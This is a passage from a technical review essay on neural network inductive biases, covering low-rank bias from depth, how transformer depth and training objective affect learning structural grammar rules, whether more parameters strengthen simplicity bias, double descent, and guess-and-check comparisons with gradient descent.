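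In a simulation with 16 classes, the average effective rank was 15 with one matrix after the features and fell toward 4 as the number of matrices grew. The simulation followed equations for the singular values, using specially structured starting weights for which 4 is the lowest rank that training can reach, so the rank may not fall that far in an ordinary 16-class classifier. In experiments that added up to eight layers on top of a real image classifier, the effective rank also fell with depth, more strongly on handwritten digits than on CIFAR-10.

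Greater width had the opposite effect. In very wide networks with small random starting weights, the first training steps push all the classes apart almost equally, which leads toward neural collapse. Garrod and colleagues found higher final ranks in wider networks, and Súkeník and colleagues found that wider versions of their model reached neural collapse more often, even though that solution had a higher loss. A model that grows both wider and deeper may therefore not move toward lower rank.

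### Does low rank make features more abstract?

Discarding some directions in the input can remove noise. Jacot trained a deep autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on handwritten digits. Given a noisy digit, it returned a cleaner one. Jacot's explanation is that a network that recovers the true rank keeps only the directions along which the training data vary.

However, the weight decay penalty depends only on how strong a direction is, not on what it represents. Suppose a linear network has one direction of strength 2 and another of strength 0.1. With one layer, the penalty is 0.01 for the weak direction and 4 for the strong one. With ten layers, the penalties are 6.3 and 11.5, so weight decay favours dropping the weak direction much more strongly. This removes surface detail if the weak direction carries noise in the pixels, but if it carries a relation between objects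 while the strong direction carries their colour, the network loses the relation and keeps colour as a shortcut.

The classifier results have the same limitation. In the model of Súkeník and colleagues, any class can take any pair of directions, so two classes that share a direction need not have anything in common. Lower rank didn't reliably improve generalization either. Garrod and colleagues compared 45 digit classifiers and found that those with lower effective rank generally had lower test accuracy.

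For a network with a single output, rank can't distinguish a surface rule from an abstract one. A matrix with one row has only one singular value, the length of that row, so at every depth the solution with the lowest weight penalty is the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. In the earlier example where 2b₁ + b₂ has to equal 1, that solution is (0.4, 0.2) for a fully connected linear network, however many layers it has. If x₁ stands for colour and x₂ for shape, adding layers doesn't make the solution rely less on colour.

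Nonlinear rules with a single output also tie, because their bottleneck rank can't exceed 1. Jacot suggests informally that a deep network minimizes something like

k + (C(g) + C(h))/L,

where C measures the weight needed to compute each part. When two rules have the same k, the cheaper computation wins. On the coloured digits that would probably be colour, since a single weighted sum of the pixels is enough to measure it.

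Morwani and colleagues describe low-rank weights as a consequence of the same simplicity bias that made their networks take the shortcut of using only the threshold input. Those networks have only one hidden layer, so low-rank weights are not a sign of depth either.

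## Do deeper transformers choose structural rules over surface patterns?

Grammar experiments can test whether extra layers make a network more likely to learn an abstract rule, which the low-rank theory doesn't predict. Researchers train transformers of different depths on sentences that fit both a rule about sentence structure and a rule about word order. Transformers with about six layers learn the structural rule more often than very shallow ones, but adding more layers beyond that helps little and can hurt. The training data and objective can matter more than depth.

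### Two rules for making a question

In the question-formation task, a model turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". A model could move the first auxiliary (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the structural rule). Here both rules move "does" and give the right question.

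The rules disagree about "My walrus who doesn't sing does move":

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |
| Structural | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The training set contains 50,000 questions, none of them made from a sentence with a clause like "who doesn't sing" after the subject. It also contains 50,000 statements that the model only has to copy. Some of these do have such a clause, so the model sees sentences of this kind without learning how to turn them into questions. The held-out questions are made from such sentences, and a model puts the right auxiliary first in all of them if it follows the structural rule and in none if it follows the linear rule. The main clause's auxiliary is an abstract feature because identifying it depends on the sentence's structure, not on which auxiliary comes first.

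### Longer training and a different objective

Early results suggested that transformers follow word order. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained three-layer transformers from ten random starts. The median model put the structurally correct auxiliary first in 0.03% of held-out questions. One type of recurrent network, an older design that reads one word at a time, did so in 32.9%.

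Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that much longer training changes the result. Their models mastered ordinary sentences early but kept improving on the held-out ones. At the best depth, average held-out accuracy rose from under 40%, when earlier researchers would have stopped training, to a little under 90% after 300,000 steps.

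They trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten random starts at each depth, and counted the runs that passed 80%. Most medium-depth runs did, but few or none of the shallow or deep ones did. The best models also computed in the most tree-like way, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. But even the models that failed had internal trees close to the correct grammar, so they may have represented the structure without using it to choose the verb.

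Ahuja and colleagues found another reason for the early failures. Petty and Frank had used a sequence-to-sequence objective, which scores a model only on the question it produces. A language-modelling objective also scores it on predicting each word of the original statement. Six-layer language models trained for 300,000 steps averaged about 75% on held-out questions. Ahuja and colleagues tried four other objectives at depths from 2 to 16 layers, and none did as well. A 12-layer model that worked like a language model but was scored only on the question came closest, at 60%. The objective probably explains more of Petty and Frank's result than shallowness or early stopping does.

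### Depth compared with width and size

Adding layers also adds weights, so a deeper model might do better only because it is larger. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, compared the two explanations using T5 models, which have separate stacks of layers for reading input and writing output. They fine-tuned versions that were pretrained on web text and differed in one dimension at a time, using the ambiguous questions and a similar task with passive sentences. They then fitted lines relating the accuracy of complete outputs to the number of weights, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the extra weights came from more layers, 0.25 when they came from wider feed-forward layers, and 0.13 when they came from wider embeddings.

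They also pretrained smaller models from scratch on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. With width fixed, the models put the structurally correct auxiliary first this often:

| Layers in each stack | Pretrained on speech to children | Pretrained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

The differences between 8 and 16 layers are smaller than the variation between fine-tuning runs. Adding width worked less well than adding depth. An 8-layer model with 268 million weights scored 57% and 26%, well below the 8-layer model in the table, which had 75 million. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

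In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues instead held the number of weights fixed, at 41, 134 or 374 million, by making the feed-forward layers narrower as they added layers. Their tests required models to combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Deeper models generally did better, even when compared with shallower models that predicted text equally well. But on three of the four tests, accuracy levelled off after two to six layers.

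Most of the gains were also less abstract. On one test, deeper models got better at using a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training had shown it only as a subject. But even the deep models of the largest size consistently failed on new sentence structures, such as more deeply nested clauses. On the passive-sentence test, which does set a structural rule against a positional one, deeper models did better at the two smaller sizes, but results were uneven at the largest.

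### Average accuracy hides a split

An average of 70% could mean that every model follows the structural rule 70% of the time, or that 70% of models always follow it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found the first pattern in shallower models and the second in deeper ones. They trained 80 models with three layers and 80 with six, using copied sentences that mostly encouraged the structural rule. The three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%.

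The deeper models were therefore more consistent, but some of them consistently followed the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that three layers are too few to learn either rule properly. That is hard to reconcile with Petty and Frank's results. Their three-layer transformers followed the linear rule almost perfectly, although they had a different design and training objective.

The split also makes small experiments unreliable. If 70% of models at some depth learn the structural rule, five or fewer models in a batch of ten will learn it about 15% of the time. Small differences between neighbouring depths in Murty and colleagues' experiment may therefore be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain why so few of the deepest models learned the rule.

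### The rest of the data can decide the rule

The copied statements do not show how to make a question, but they strongly affect which rule a model learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer models from 50 random starts on different sets of copied statements. None of the 50 models learned the structural rule when the set had no statements in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. When all the copied statements had such a clause, models strongly favoured the structural rule.

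When the data mixed sentence types, some runs kept switching between the rules. Those that settled ended at either 0% or 100%. Qin and colleagues argue that the slow improvement Murty and colleagues saw comes from competition between the parts of the data that encourage each rule. When the data encourages only one rule, the model learns it without a long delay.

Both rules can also exist in one network. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained model that scored 30% on the held-out questions and removed some of its attention heads, the parts that draw information from other words. With one set of heads left, the model followed the structural rule and scored 100%, while with another set it followed the linear rule and scored 0% but still handled ordinary sentences perfectly. They could usually find both sets until the end of training, even as the whole model moved toward the structural rule.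 They chose the heads using some of the held-out questions, but the same search found neither rule in untrained networks. When they added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer find a set of heads that followed the linear rule.

### Comparing grammars

To explain why language modelling favours structure, Ahuja and colleagues asked which grammar an ideal statistician would infer from the training sentences. By Bayes' rule, leaving out a constant,

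log posterior = log prior + log likelihood.

A grammar with more symbols and rules has a lower prior, and the likelihood measures how well the grammar predicts the sentences. This analysis used a simpler task, in which a verb agrees either with its subject (the structural rule) or with the most recent noun (the linear rule). After "my zebra by the yaks", the structural rule gives "swims" and the linear rule gives "swim".

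They compared four grammars. One builds phrases inside phrases, and one generates words from left to right and follows the linear rule. A third lists every type of sentence, and a fourth lets any kind of word follow any other. Values closer to zero are better:

| Grammar | Log prior, 120 sentence types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
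| Phrases inside phrases | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Left to right | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 types of sentence, the phrase grammar scores best because it needs far fewer rules than the left-to-right grammar and predicts the data almost as well. Transformers trained on these sentences chose the structurally correct verb almost every time. With 12 types, the any-order grammar scores best, and transformers chose the correct verb only about half the time. Changing the depth of these transformers from 2 to 12 layers did not make them prefer the structural rule.

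The match is suggestive, but it covers only two datasets and depends on counting each sentence type once. If each of the 50,000 sentences the transformers saw counted separately, the likelihood would outweigh the prior, and the list would beat the phrase grammar by tens of thousands.

A model can also learn a structural rule without learning it in a fully abstract form. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then on English text that fitted both agreement rules. English evidence for the structural rule in the first stage raised final accuracy by 5.45 percentage points, while the same kind of evidence in German, Russian or Japanese raised it by only 0.53 to 1.68 points. English evidence did not help when the second stage used different codes for the same words, so what these models learned about structure was still tied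 to particular words.

### Low rank, medium depth or enough layers

These results don't fit well with a steady preference for low rank. If each added layer strengthened that preference, and the structural rule had the lower rank, accuracy should keep rising with depth, but it levels off or falls. It also isn't clear that the structural rule has the lower rank. Jacot's theory does allow for a best range of depths, which should widen with more data, but Murty and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data.

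The evidence that an intermediate depth works best comes mainly from Murty and colleagues, and the finding may not hold in general. Mueller and Linzen found no clear drop at 16 layers, and the most successful alternative objective in Ahuja and colleagues' study worked best with 12 layers. Murty and colleagues tried two lower learning rates without improvement, so their deep models probably didn't fail because the rate was too high. But models learn the structural rule late in training, and the deeper ones may have needed more than 300,000 steps. Ahuja and colleagues don't explain why deep models failed.

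The best explanation for why accuracy rises and then levels off is that a transformer needs enough layers to compute the rule. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, construct transformers that can predict the next word in languages with a fixed number of nested levels. The number of layers in these transformers grows in proportion to the number of levels, but this doesn't prove that a shallower transformer would fail or that training would find the same solution.

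*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares one-layer and two-layer models trained on the same artificial grammars. For grammars that models learn in stages, the two-layer models reached the lowest loss possible given the preceding text, while the one-layer models plateaued above it. For sparser grammars, the second layer made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues found a similar threshold in arithmetic, where one-layer models could not add numbers longer than those in training, however wide they were.

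The restriction bias created by having too few layers explains only part of the results. It doesn't explain why some six-layer models learned the linear rule while others, trained on the same data, learned the structural one.

What each layer can compute also matters. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) trained five-layer transformers with about 200,000 weights. The ordinary version usually put the structurally correct auxiliary first, but its complete questions more often followed the linear rule. The first-word scores used in many of these studies can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the structural rule. DuSell and Cotterell then replaced the attention in one layer with a stack, a form of memory suited to tracking unfinished phrases. The average probability of a completely correct question rose to 32%, compared with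 the 0% typical of earlier work. On a task that involved changing verb tense, however, this version still preferred the linear rule.

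## Do more parameters strengthen or weaken the preference for simple functions?

Extra layers let a transformer compute structural rules that a shallower one can't, and extra parameters of any kind let a network fit its training data in more complicated ways. Theorists have argued both that this makes complicated solutions more likely and that it makes them less likely, but each argument needs a further premise. There is decent evidence that larger models can learn simpler functions from the same data. However, this could happen even if the preference for simple functions stayed the same, because training a larger network selects from more functions.

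### Two arguments from capacity

The argument that extra parameters weaken the preference has three steps:

1. A larger network can represent more functions, including some that amount to a table of the training examples.
2. A network that can store the table doesn't need a rule to get the training examples right.
3. Training a larger network is therefore less likely to end at a simple rule.

The first two steps are correct, but the third doesn't follow from them. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a well-known 2017 experiment in which standard image classifiers fitted random labels almost perfectly. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks must have memorized them. The same networks could have memorized the real labels too, but they evidently did something better, because they classified new images well after training on those labels.

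A weaker version of the argument still holds. A network too small to store the table must compress the data to fit it, while a large network doesn't have to. Adding parameters removes this restriction bias, which may be why Sobotka and colleagues' smaller models made better use of the invented family tree.

The opposite argument starts from the map from parameters to functions, which takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. Many settings compute the same function. The argument is:

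1. Simple functions fill a larger share of the weight settings than complicated ones.
2. Adding parameters increases this advantage.
3. Training tends to end at functions with a large share.

Experiments described below support the first premise. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) regards the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this premise. The sampling tests in the next section examine the third premise. Only the second premise concerns size, and people often take it for granted.

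### A toy count

Suppose a network's weights consist of 20 bits. A simple function needs 10 of them to have particular values and ignores the rest, while a complicated function needs all 20. Now add 10 bits that neither function uses:

| Bits in the network | Settings that compute the simple function | Settings that compute the complicated function | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
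| 30 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The odds between the two functions stay the same, even though the simple one gains about a million settings and the complicated one only about a thousand. In general, a function that needs k bits fills a 2^(−k) share of the settings, however many unused bits there are. Extra parameters can therefore strengthen the preference only if they affect what the network computes.

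In a real network they do, because somebody or something has to switch them off. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, counted the ways in which a wide network can copy a narrow one when every weight takes one of Q values. With one hidden layer and no constants, the wide network copies the incoming weights of the narrow network's units, copies their outgoing weights, and sets the outgoing weights of all its other units to zero. With d inputs, n* units in the narrow network and n in the wide one, this fixes dn* + n weights, so the function's share of the settings is at least

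Q^(−(dn* + n)).

In a network with 100 inputs and 16 possible values (4 bits) per weight, a function that needs five hidden units takes 2,200 bits to specify at width 50 and 4,000 bits at width 500, although the wider network has ten times as many weights. A function that needs six units takes 400 more bits at either width, so by this count, widening the network doesn't change the odds between the two functions.

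The formula for deeper networks gives a different answer. Each second-layer unit that the function uses has to ignore every first-layer unit that the function doesn't use. Each additional second-layer unit therefore fixes 51 weights at width 50 and 501 at width 500, including its constant, so the odds against the more complicated function grow with width. This would be the missing premise, but it depends on the architecture. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider networks in which each unit has its own scaling number, as with batch normalization. In these networks, a unit can be silenced once for all later units, so the number of parameters that an additional unit fixes no longer depends on width. All these figures are also only lower limits on a function's share, since a network may compute the same function in ways not counted here. They show how width could strengthen the preference, but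 they don't prove that it does.

In *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026) look for such an effect in networks with continuous weights. If a network with weights u and v computes uvx, doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged, so infinitely many weight settings give the same function. To compare these infinite sets, they add noise and weight decay to training and let it run until the distribution of weights settles. They then reduce the weight decay towards zero and track how fast each function's set grows relative to the others.

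In diagonal networks, all the sets grow alike at any width and depth, so the redundancy produces no preference. In linear networks that mix their inputs, the sets for low-rank functions are larger. For two-by-two matrices, the formula gives a matrix with singular values (1, 0.1) about 2.4 times the weight of one with (1, 1), if both fit equally well. Simulations with four-by-four matrices and no weight decay seemed to approach the predicted distribution. In these examples, the input, hidden layer and output are all the same size, so they don't isolate the effect of extra hidden units.

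ReLU networks have a stronger tendency, which is to make units inactive. With some losses, the stationary distribution concentrates on networks whose output is zero, which the paper calls heat death. This is a preference for simplicity, but it doesn't help the network learn.

### What random networks compute

The best direct measurements of the map from parameters to functions come from *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023). They used functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes each function, and there are 2^128 functions. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a standard compression method could make its string. Then they drew 100 million random weight settings for a network with ten layers of 40 units and recorded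 which function each setting produced.

The probability of a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K). But the number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K, and the two effects nearly cancel:

(number of functions) × (probability of each) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = 1.

A random network was therefore about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity, whereas a function drawn at random from the full list is almost certain to be complex.

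To test whether the bias toward simple functions affects learning, researchers needed networks with a weaker bias. They made these by using the tanh activation function and enlarging the random starting weights. When the weights are large enough, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network is called chaotic. Chaotic networks still heavily favoured simple functions, producing the simplest about 10^25 times as often as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complicated functions.

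Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on half of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other half. When the target function was simple, the ordinary networks made far fewer errors than the chaotic ones, which usually learned a function more complicated than the target. Both kinds did badly when the target was very complicated.

Another of their tests bears on the argument that more parameters weaken the preference for simple functions. They discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a complexity limit, then gradually raised the limit. Errors rose steadily for a learner that picks at random among all functions that fit the data, but barely changed for ordinary networks once the limit had passed the complexity of the target function. Access to complicated functions therefore does little harm when the preference for simple ones is strong enough.

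None of this shows that adding parameters strengthens the preference, and one result suggests the opposite. In tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, extra layers pushed the network further into the chaotic regime and made generalization worse. This need not contradict the finding that deeper random networks have features of lower rank, because the two results use different measures of simplicity. A function that depends on a single direction can still rise and fall many times along it. In networks with the max(0, ·) step, the size of the starting weights hardly affected the bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues also report that they couldn't make any network's bias much stronger than the ordinary one.

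### Double descent

As networks trained on the same data get larger, their test error can follow a curve called double descent. It first falls, as the networks become able to capture the pattern in the data, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example. Beyond the threshold it falls again, often below its earlier minimum.

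Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, summarized the main experiments in the forum post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (2019). Researchers had found double descent in convolutional networks and transformers, both as the networks grew and as training went on longer. In one case, training on four and a half times as many examples raised the test loss, because the additional examples moved the threshold up to the size of the network. Wrong labels made the peak higher.

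The usual explanation is that a network at the threshold can fit all the training data, including the wrong labels, in very few ways, so its inductive bias has little effect on which one it learns. A larger network has many ways to fit the same data, and its inductive bias can lead it to one that generalizes well.

In a second post, *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger drew a stronger conclusion. Past the threshold, all the networks fit the training data perfectly, so a larger network's better results must come from its inductive bias rather than a better fit. If that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger networks must be simpler. Hubinger meant that their "essential complexity" is lower, not that the full list of weights has a shorter description, since weights contain a lot of noise. Hubinger cared about this because of what it might imply about the goals that training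 selects, which a later section discusses.

Even if the conclusion is right, the larger network may not have a stronger preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount an argument by Mikhail Belkin, who helped make double descent widely known. If the larger network can compute everything the smaller one can, its simplest perfect fit is at least as simple as the smaller network's, and may be simpler. A learner that always picks the simplest fit can therefore do better with the larger network, even though its preference hasn't changed.

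The equation 2b₁ + b₂ = 1 from earlier sections illustrates this. A small model that receives only x₂ has to use b₂ = 1, so its sum of squares is 1. A larger model that also receives x₁ and minimizes the sum of squares reaches (b₁, b₂) = (0.4, 0.2), where the sum is only 0.2. The larger model's solution is simpler as measured by the sum of squares, but more complicated as measured by the number of inputs it uses.

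The commenter in the first section who distinguished smooth functions from functions with short descriptions made the same kind of objection to Hubinger. The double descent experiments measured only the networks' errors, so they don't show which kind of simplicity the larger networks have.

Better generalization is also weak evidence of simplicity. Geiger and colleagues found that averaging 20 networks of moderate width helped about as much as widening one, and there is no obvious reason for the average of 20 functions to be simpler than each of them. Part of the second descent could come from the same reduction in random differences. On some tasks, better networks learn more complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different activation functions to predict an image's class as a point on a numerical scale. The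 more accurate networks had more complex functions, as measured by how much the output rises and falls along a line between two training images. There was no clear relation when the same images came with an ordinary classification task.

Another commenter objected that the peak appears only when people train far longer than necessary. If training stops once results on held-out data stop improving, results improve steadily with network size. In this commenter's view, greater flexibility and a better inductive bias both contribute smoothly to that improvement at every size. The objection seriously weakens the inference, because not all networks that stop early have fitted the training data perfectly, so a larger one may do better simply because it fits that data better.

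### Do larger models compress better after training?

Wilson argues that more parameters bring both more flexibility and a stronger bias toward compression, so that a larger network can take less memory to store after training than a smaller one. The main evidence is a quantity called effective dimensionality:

N_eff = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

Each λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in one direction of weight space, and α is a constant that sets how small a curvature counts as flat. A sharply curved direction adds almost 1 to the sum, and a flat one adds almost nothing. With curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 and α = 1, the sum is about 1.9, so the data determine roughly two of the three parameters. As Wilson widened an image classifier step by step, its effective dimensionality rose until the network could fit all the training data, then fell along with the test loss.

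Measuring flatness gives better evidence than test error alone, because it measures a property of the solution. But as Wilson acknowledges, flatness depends on which weights are used to represent the function. In a network with max(0, ·) activations, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes the curvature but not the function.

Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions take up a growing share of the space as parameters are added, and they tend to be compressible. This restates the second premise of the strengthening argument. It isn't enough for the volume of flat solutions to grow exponentially, because the complicated function's settings multiplied just as fast in the toy count. Wilson calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question.

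For language models, the most direct evidence that more parameters strengthen the preference for simple functions comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). It reports how much probability GPT-3 models of several sizes assigned to number sequences generated by formulas of different lengths. For example, (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and this pattern was stronger in the larger models than in much smaller ones such as Ada.

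A larger model may be better at identifying the formula behind 0, 3, 8, 15. A model that can't identify the formula can't give the next number a high probability, whatever its bias, so the result mixes the two kinds of bias. The result also comes from the predictions of trained models, which reflect all the orderly sequences in their training text. It doesn't show which of two functions that fit the data would result from training.

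This matters for a widely cited claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) that models come to represent the world in the same way as they improve. One of the paper's three explanations is the Simplicity Bias Hypothesis, the idea that deep networks tend to find simple fits, and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". There are fewer simple fits than complicated ones, so larger models should end up more alike.

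The works the paper cites mostly support the first half of that sentence. The second half is supported mainly by the GPT-3 result and by experiments on low rank, which concern depth rather than size in general. The paper's own measurements show that more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar. Among 78 image models, those that did well on many tasks had the most similar representations. But the paper's other two explanations also predict this, without requiring a stronger preference for simplicity. Larger models may come closer to the same best solution because they can represent it, and models that have to solve more tasks have fewer solutions open to them.

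### When the data grow with the model

Studies of double descent and effective dimensionality compare networks of different sizes trained on the same data, but developers of language models usually increase network size and data together. One reply to Hubinger, covered in the first section, was that extra data and extra parameters have opposite effects on how strongly the simplicity bias influences what a network learns. Hubinger agreed that a human brain's model of a dog is probably more complicated than an image classifier's, because the brain has learned from far more data.

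Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied this case with the Pythia models. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight, close to the best use of a given amount of computation. Leaving out two smaller terms, their limit on a model's loss on new tokens is

training loss + C log V + Σ√C + √(2C).

V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and C is the number of weights per training token times the number of bits per weight. One omitted term is the loss from storing the weights with so few bits.

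With a fixed ratio of tokens to weights and a fixed number of bits, C is the same at every size, so the limit improves as models grow only because the other quantities shrink. According to a fitted curve, Σ falls from about 0.67 at 100 million weights to 0.39 at a billion. Rounding weights to four bits also harms larger models less. The limit is still loose. In a typical case, it allows a gap of about 1.8 between training and test loss, when the training loss is only around 2.

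Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model learns from its data. Their estimate is based on sending the training text to someone who has an identical untrained model and trains it on each token as it arrives. Early tokens take many bits because the model predicts them badly, and later ones take fewer. The number of extra bits, compared with sending all the text using the finished model, is an upper estimate of the information the model has learned. In the Pythia models, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, would therefore hold about ten times as much information in total but only a tenth as much per weight.

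Whether the larger model is "simpler" depends on whether one measures total information or information per parameter. The larger model holds more information in total, which doesn't fit a simple reading of Hubinger's claim, although that claim covered only models that fit the same data perfectly. It also uses a smaller share of its capacity, because room to memorize grows faster than the amount learned. This counts against the argument that more parameters weaken the preference for simple functions. Finzi and colleagues say that their estimate doesn't explain why the information stays so low. The estimate also concerns ordinary text, where two rules that agree on nearly everything would give nearly the same loss.

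Spare capacity may still matter when a few facts come up again and again, as those about the invented creatures did.

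## Does the preference come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

If networks prefer simple functions because those functions fill most of the space of weight settings, almost any search that fits the training data will find one. Width and depth could then change the preference only by changing how much of the space each function fills. If the preference comes from gradient descent, width and depth can also affect it by changing the path that training takes, and the starting weights, learning rate and optimizer can affect it too. To separate these causes, researchers compare trained networks with networks whose random weights happen to fit the same data. On small image tasks the trained networks usually generalize better, so the architecture doesn't explain the whole preference. Extra width mainly helps the trained networks, while the effect of depth varies from task to task.

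### Fitting the data by luck

The simplest comparison is between gradient descent and guess-and-check, in which an experimenter draws all the weights at random and redraws them until the network gets every training example right. Networks found either way fit the training data perfectly, so a difference in their average test accuracy must come from how the weights were found.

The method takes a lot of computation. Random guessing would label all 16 images from two classes correctly once in 65,536 tries, and all 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 30 images, random guessing would take about 10³⁰ tries.

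In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that guess-and-check and several other methods that don't follow gradients reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent on small training sets. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that weight settings that generalize well fill most of the space of settings that fit the training data. If so, gradient descent would generalize well mainly because such solutions are common.

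Madhow and Wang's proof about random fits shows how this could happen. A large network can switch off a unit it doesn't need by giving it a strongly negative constant, and every weight leading out of that unit can then take any value. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random fit of width W and depth D gets at most a share of about

wdWD/N

of new inputs wrong, where N is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, this is 10,000/N, so the guarantee is empty for the few dozen examples that guess-and-check can handle. Madhow and Wang also show that random fits can tolerate some wrong labels, although each one loosens the guarantee.

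### Width helped only the trained networks

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the original comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss and its gradients become tiny and learning almost stops. Guess-and-check is unaffected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class scores highest in these networks.

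Peleg and Hein trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. From standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. They also ran SGD on networks found by guess-and-check that already fitted every training image, which raised average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD therefore moved away from typical solutions toward ones that generalize better but occupy less of the weight space.

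They then varied the width and depth of LeNet, a plain network, and a small residual network. Each task was to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, usually with 32 or fewer training images. The LeNets for digits ranged from 269 weights at the narrowest to 43,746 at the widest.

Wider networks generalized better after SGD, but guess-and-check gave almost the same accuracy at every width, apart from a small improvement among the narrowest LeNets on photographs. The share of random networks that fitted the training images also hardly changed with width. The narrowest network did well when SGD trained it on 400 images, so it could represent a good solution, but SGD didn't find it with few images. Width therefore helped by changing the preference bias, not by removing a restriction on what the network could represent.

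SGD also gave wider networks larger margins, so an image had to change more before the network changed its answer. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider random networks also generalize better, but they compared only networks with the same loss after adjusting for the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein adjusted instead for how steeply the output changes with the input, wider random networks did worse at the same loss. Plain test accuracy doesn't depend on how the loss is adjusted.

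However, Peleg and Hein scaled the starting weights in the standard way rather than with μP, so widening their networks may have affected how much the features changed during training. The benefit of width might be smaller under μP, where networks of different widths learn nearly the same features early in training.

Depth had the opposite effect. Starting from a LeNet with five layers and 4,753 weights, Peleg and Hein repeatedly removed the largest layer until two layers and 198 weights remained. Deeper networks did worse under guess-and-check, and worse or no better under SGD. Since random and trained networks followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, but they don't claim that depth always hurts. They expect deeper random networks to do well with enough data, but testing this would take too much computation.

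### Counting weight settings without drawing them all

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko went beyond the limit of a few dozen images. They used networks whose weights are either +1 or −1, so a network with 75,958 weights has 2^75,958 possible weight settings. They wanted to find g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

They estimated it with the Wang-Landau method, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy. It takes a random walk through the weight settings and keeps a running estimate of g for every pair (A, Q), starting at 1:

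1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and measure the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this is more than 1.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, and add one to its count of visits.
4. When all pairs have had nearly equal numbers of visits, reset the counts, replace f with its square root, and continue until f is almost 1.

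Suppose that 1,000 times as many settings score 60% on the test as score 80%. At first the walk spends nearly all its time at 60%, so the estimate for 60% grows fastest. Once that estimate is 1,000 times the estimate for 80%, the walk accepts only one in 1,000 proposed moves from 80% to 60%, and it visits both scores equally often. So when the visits are equal, the estimates have the right ratio.

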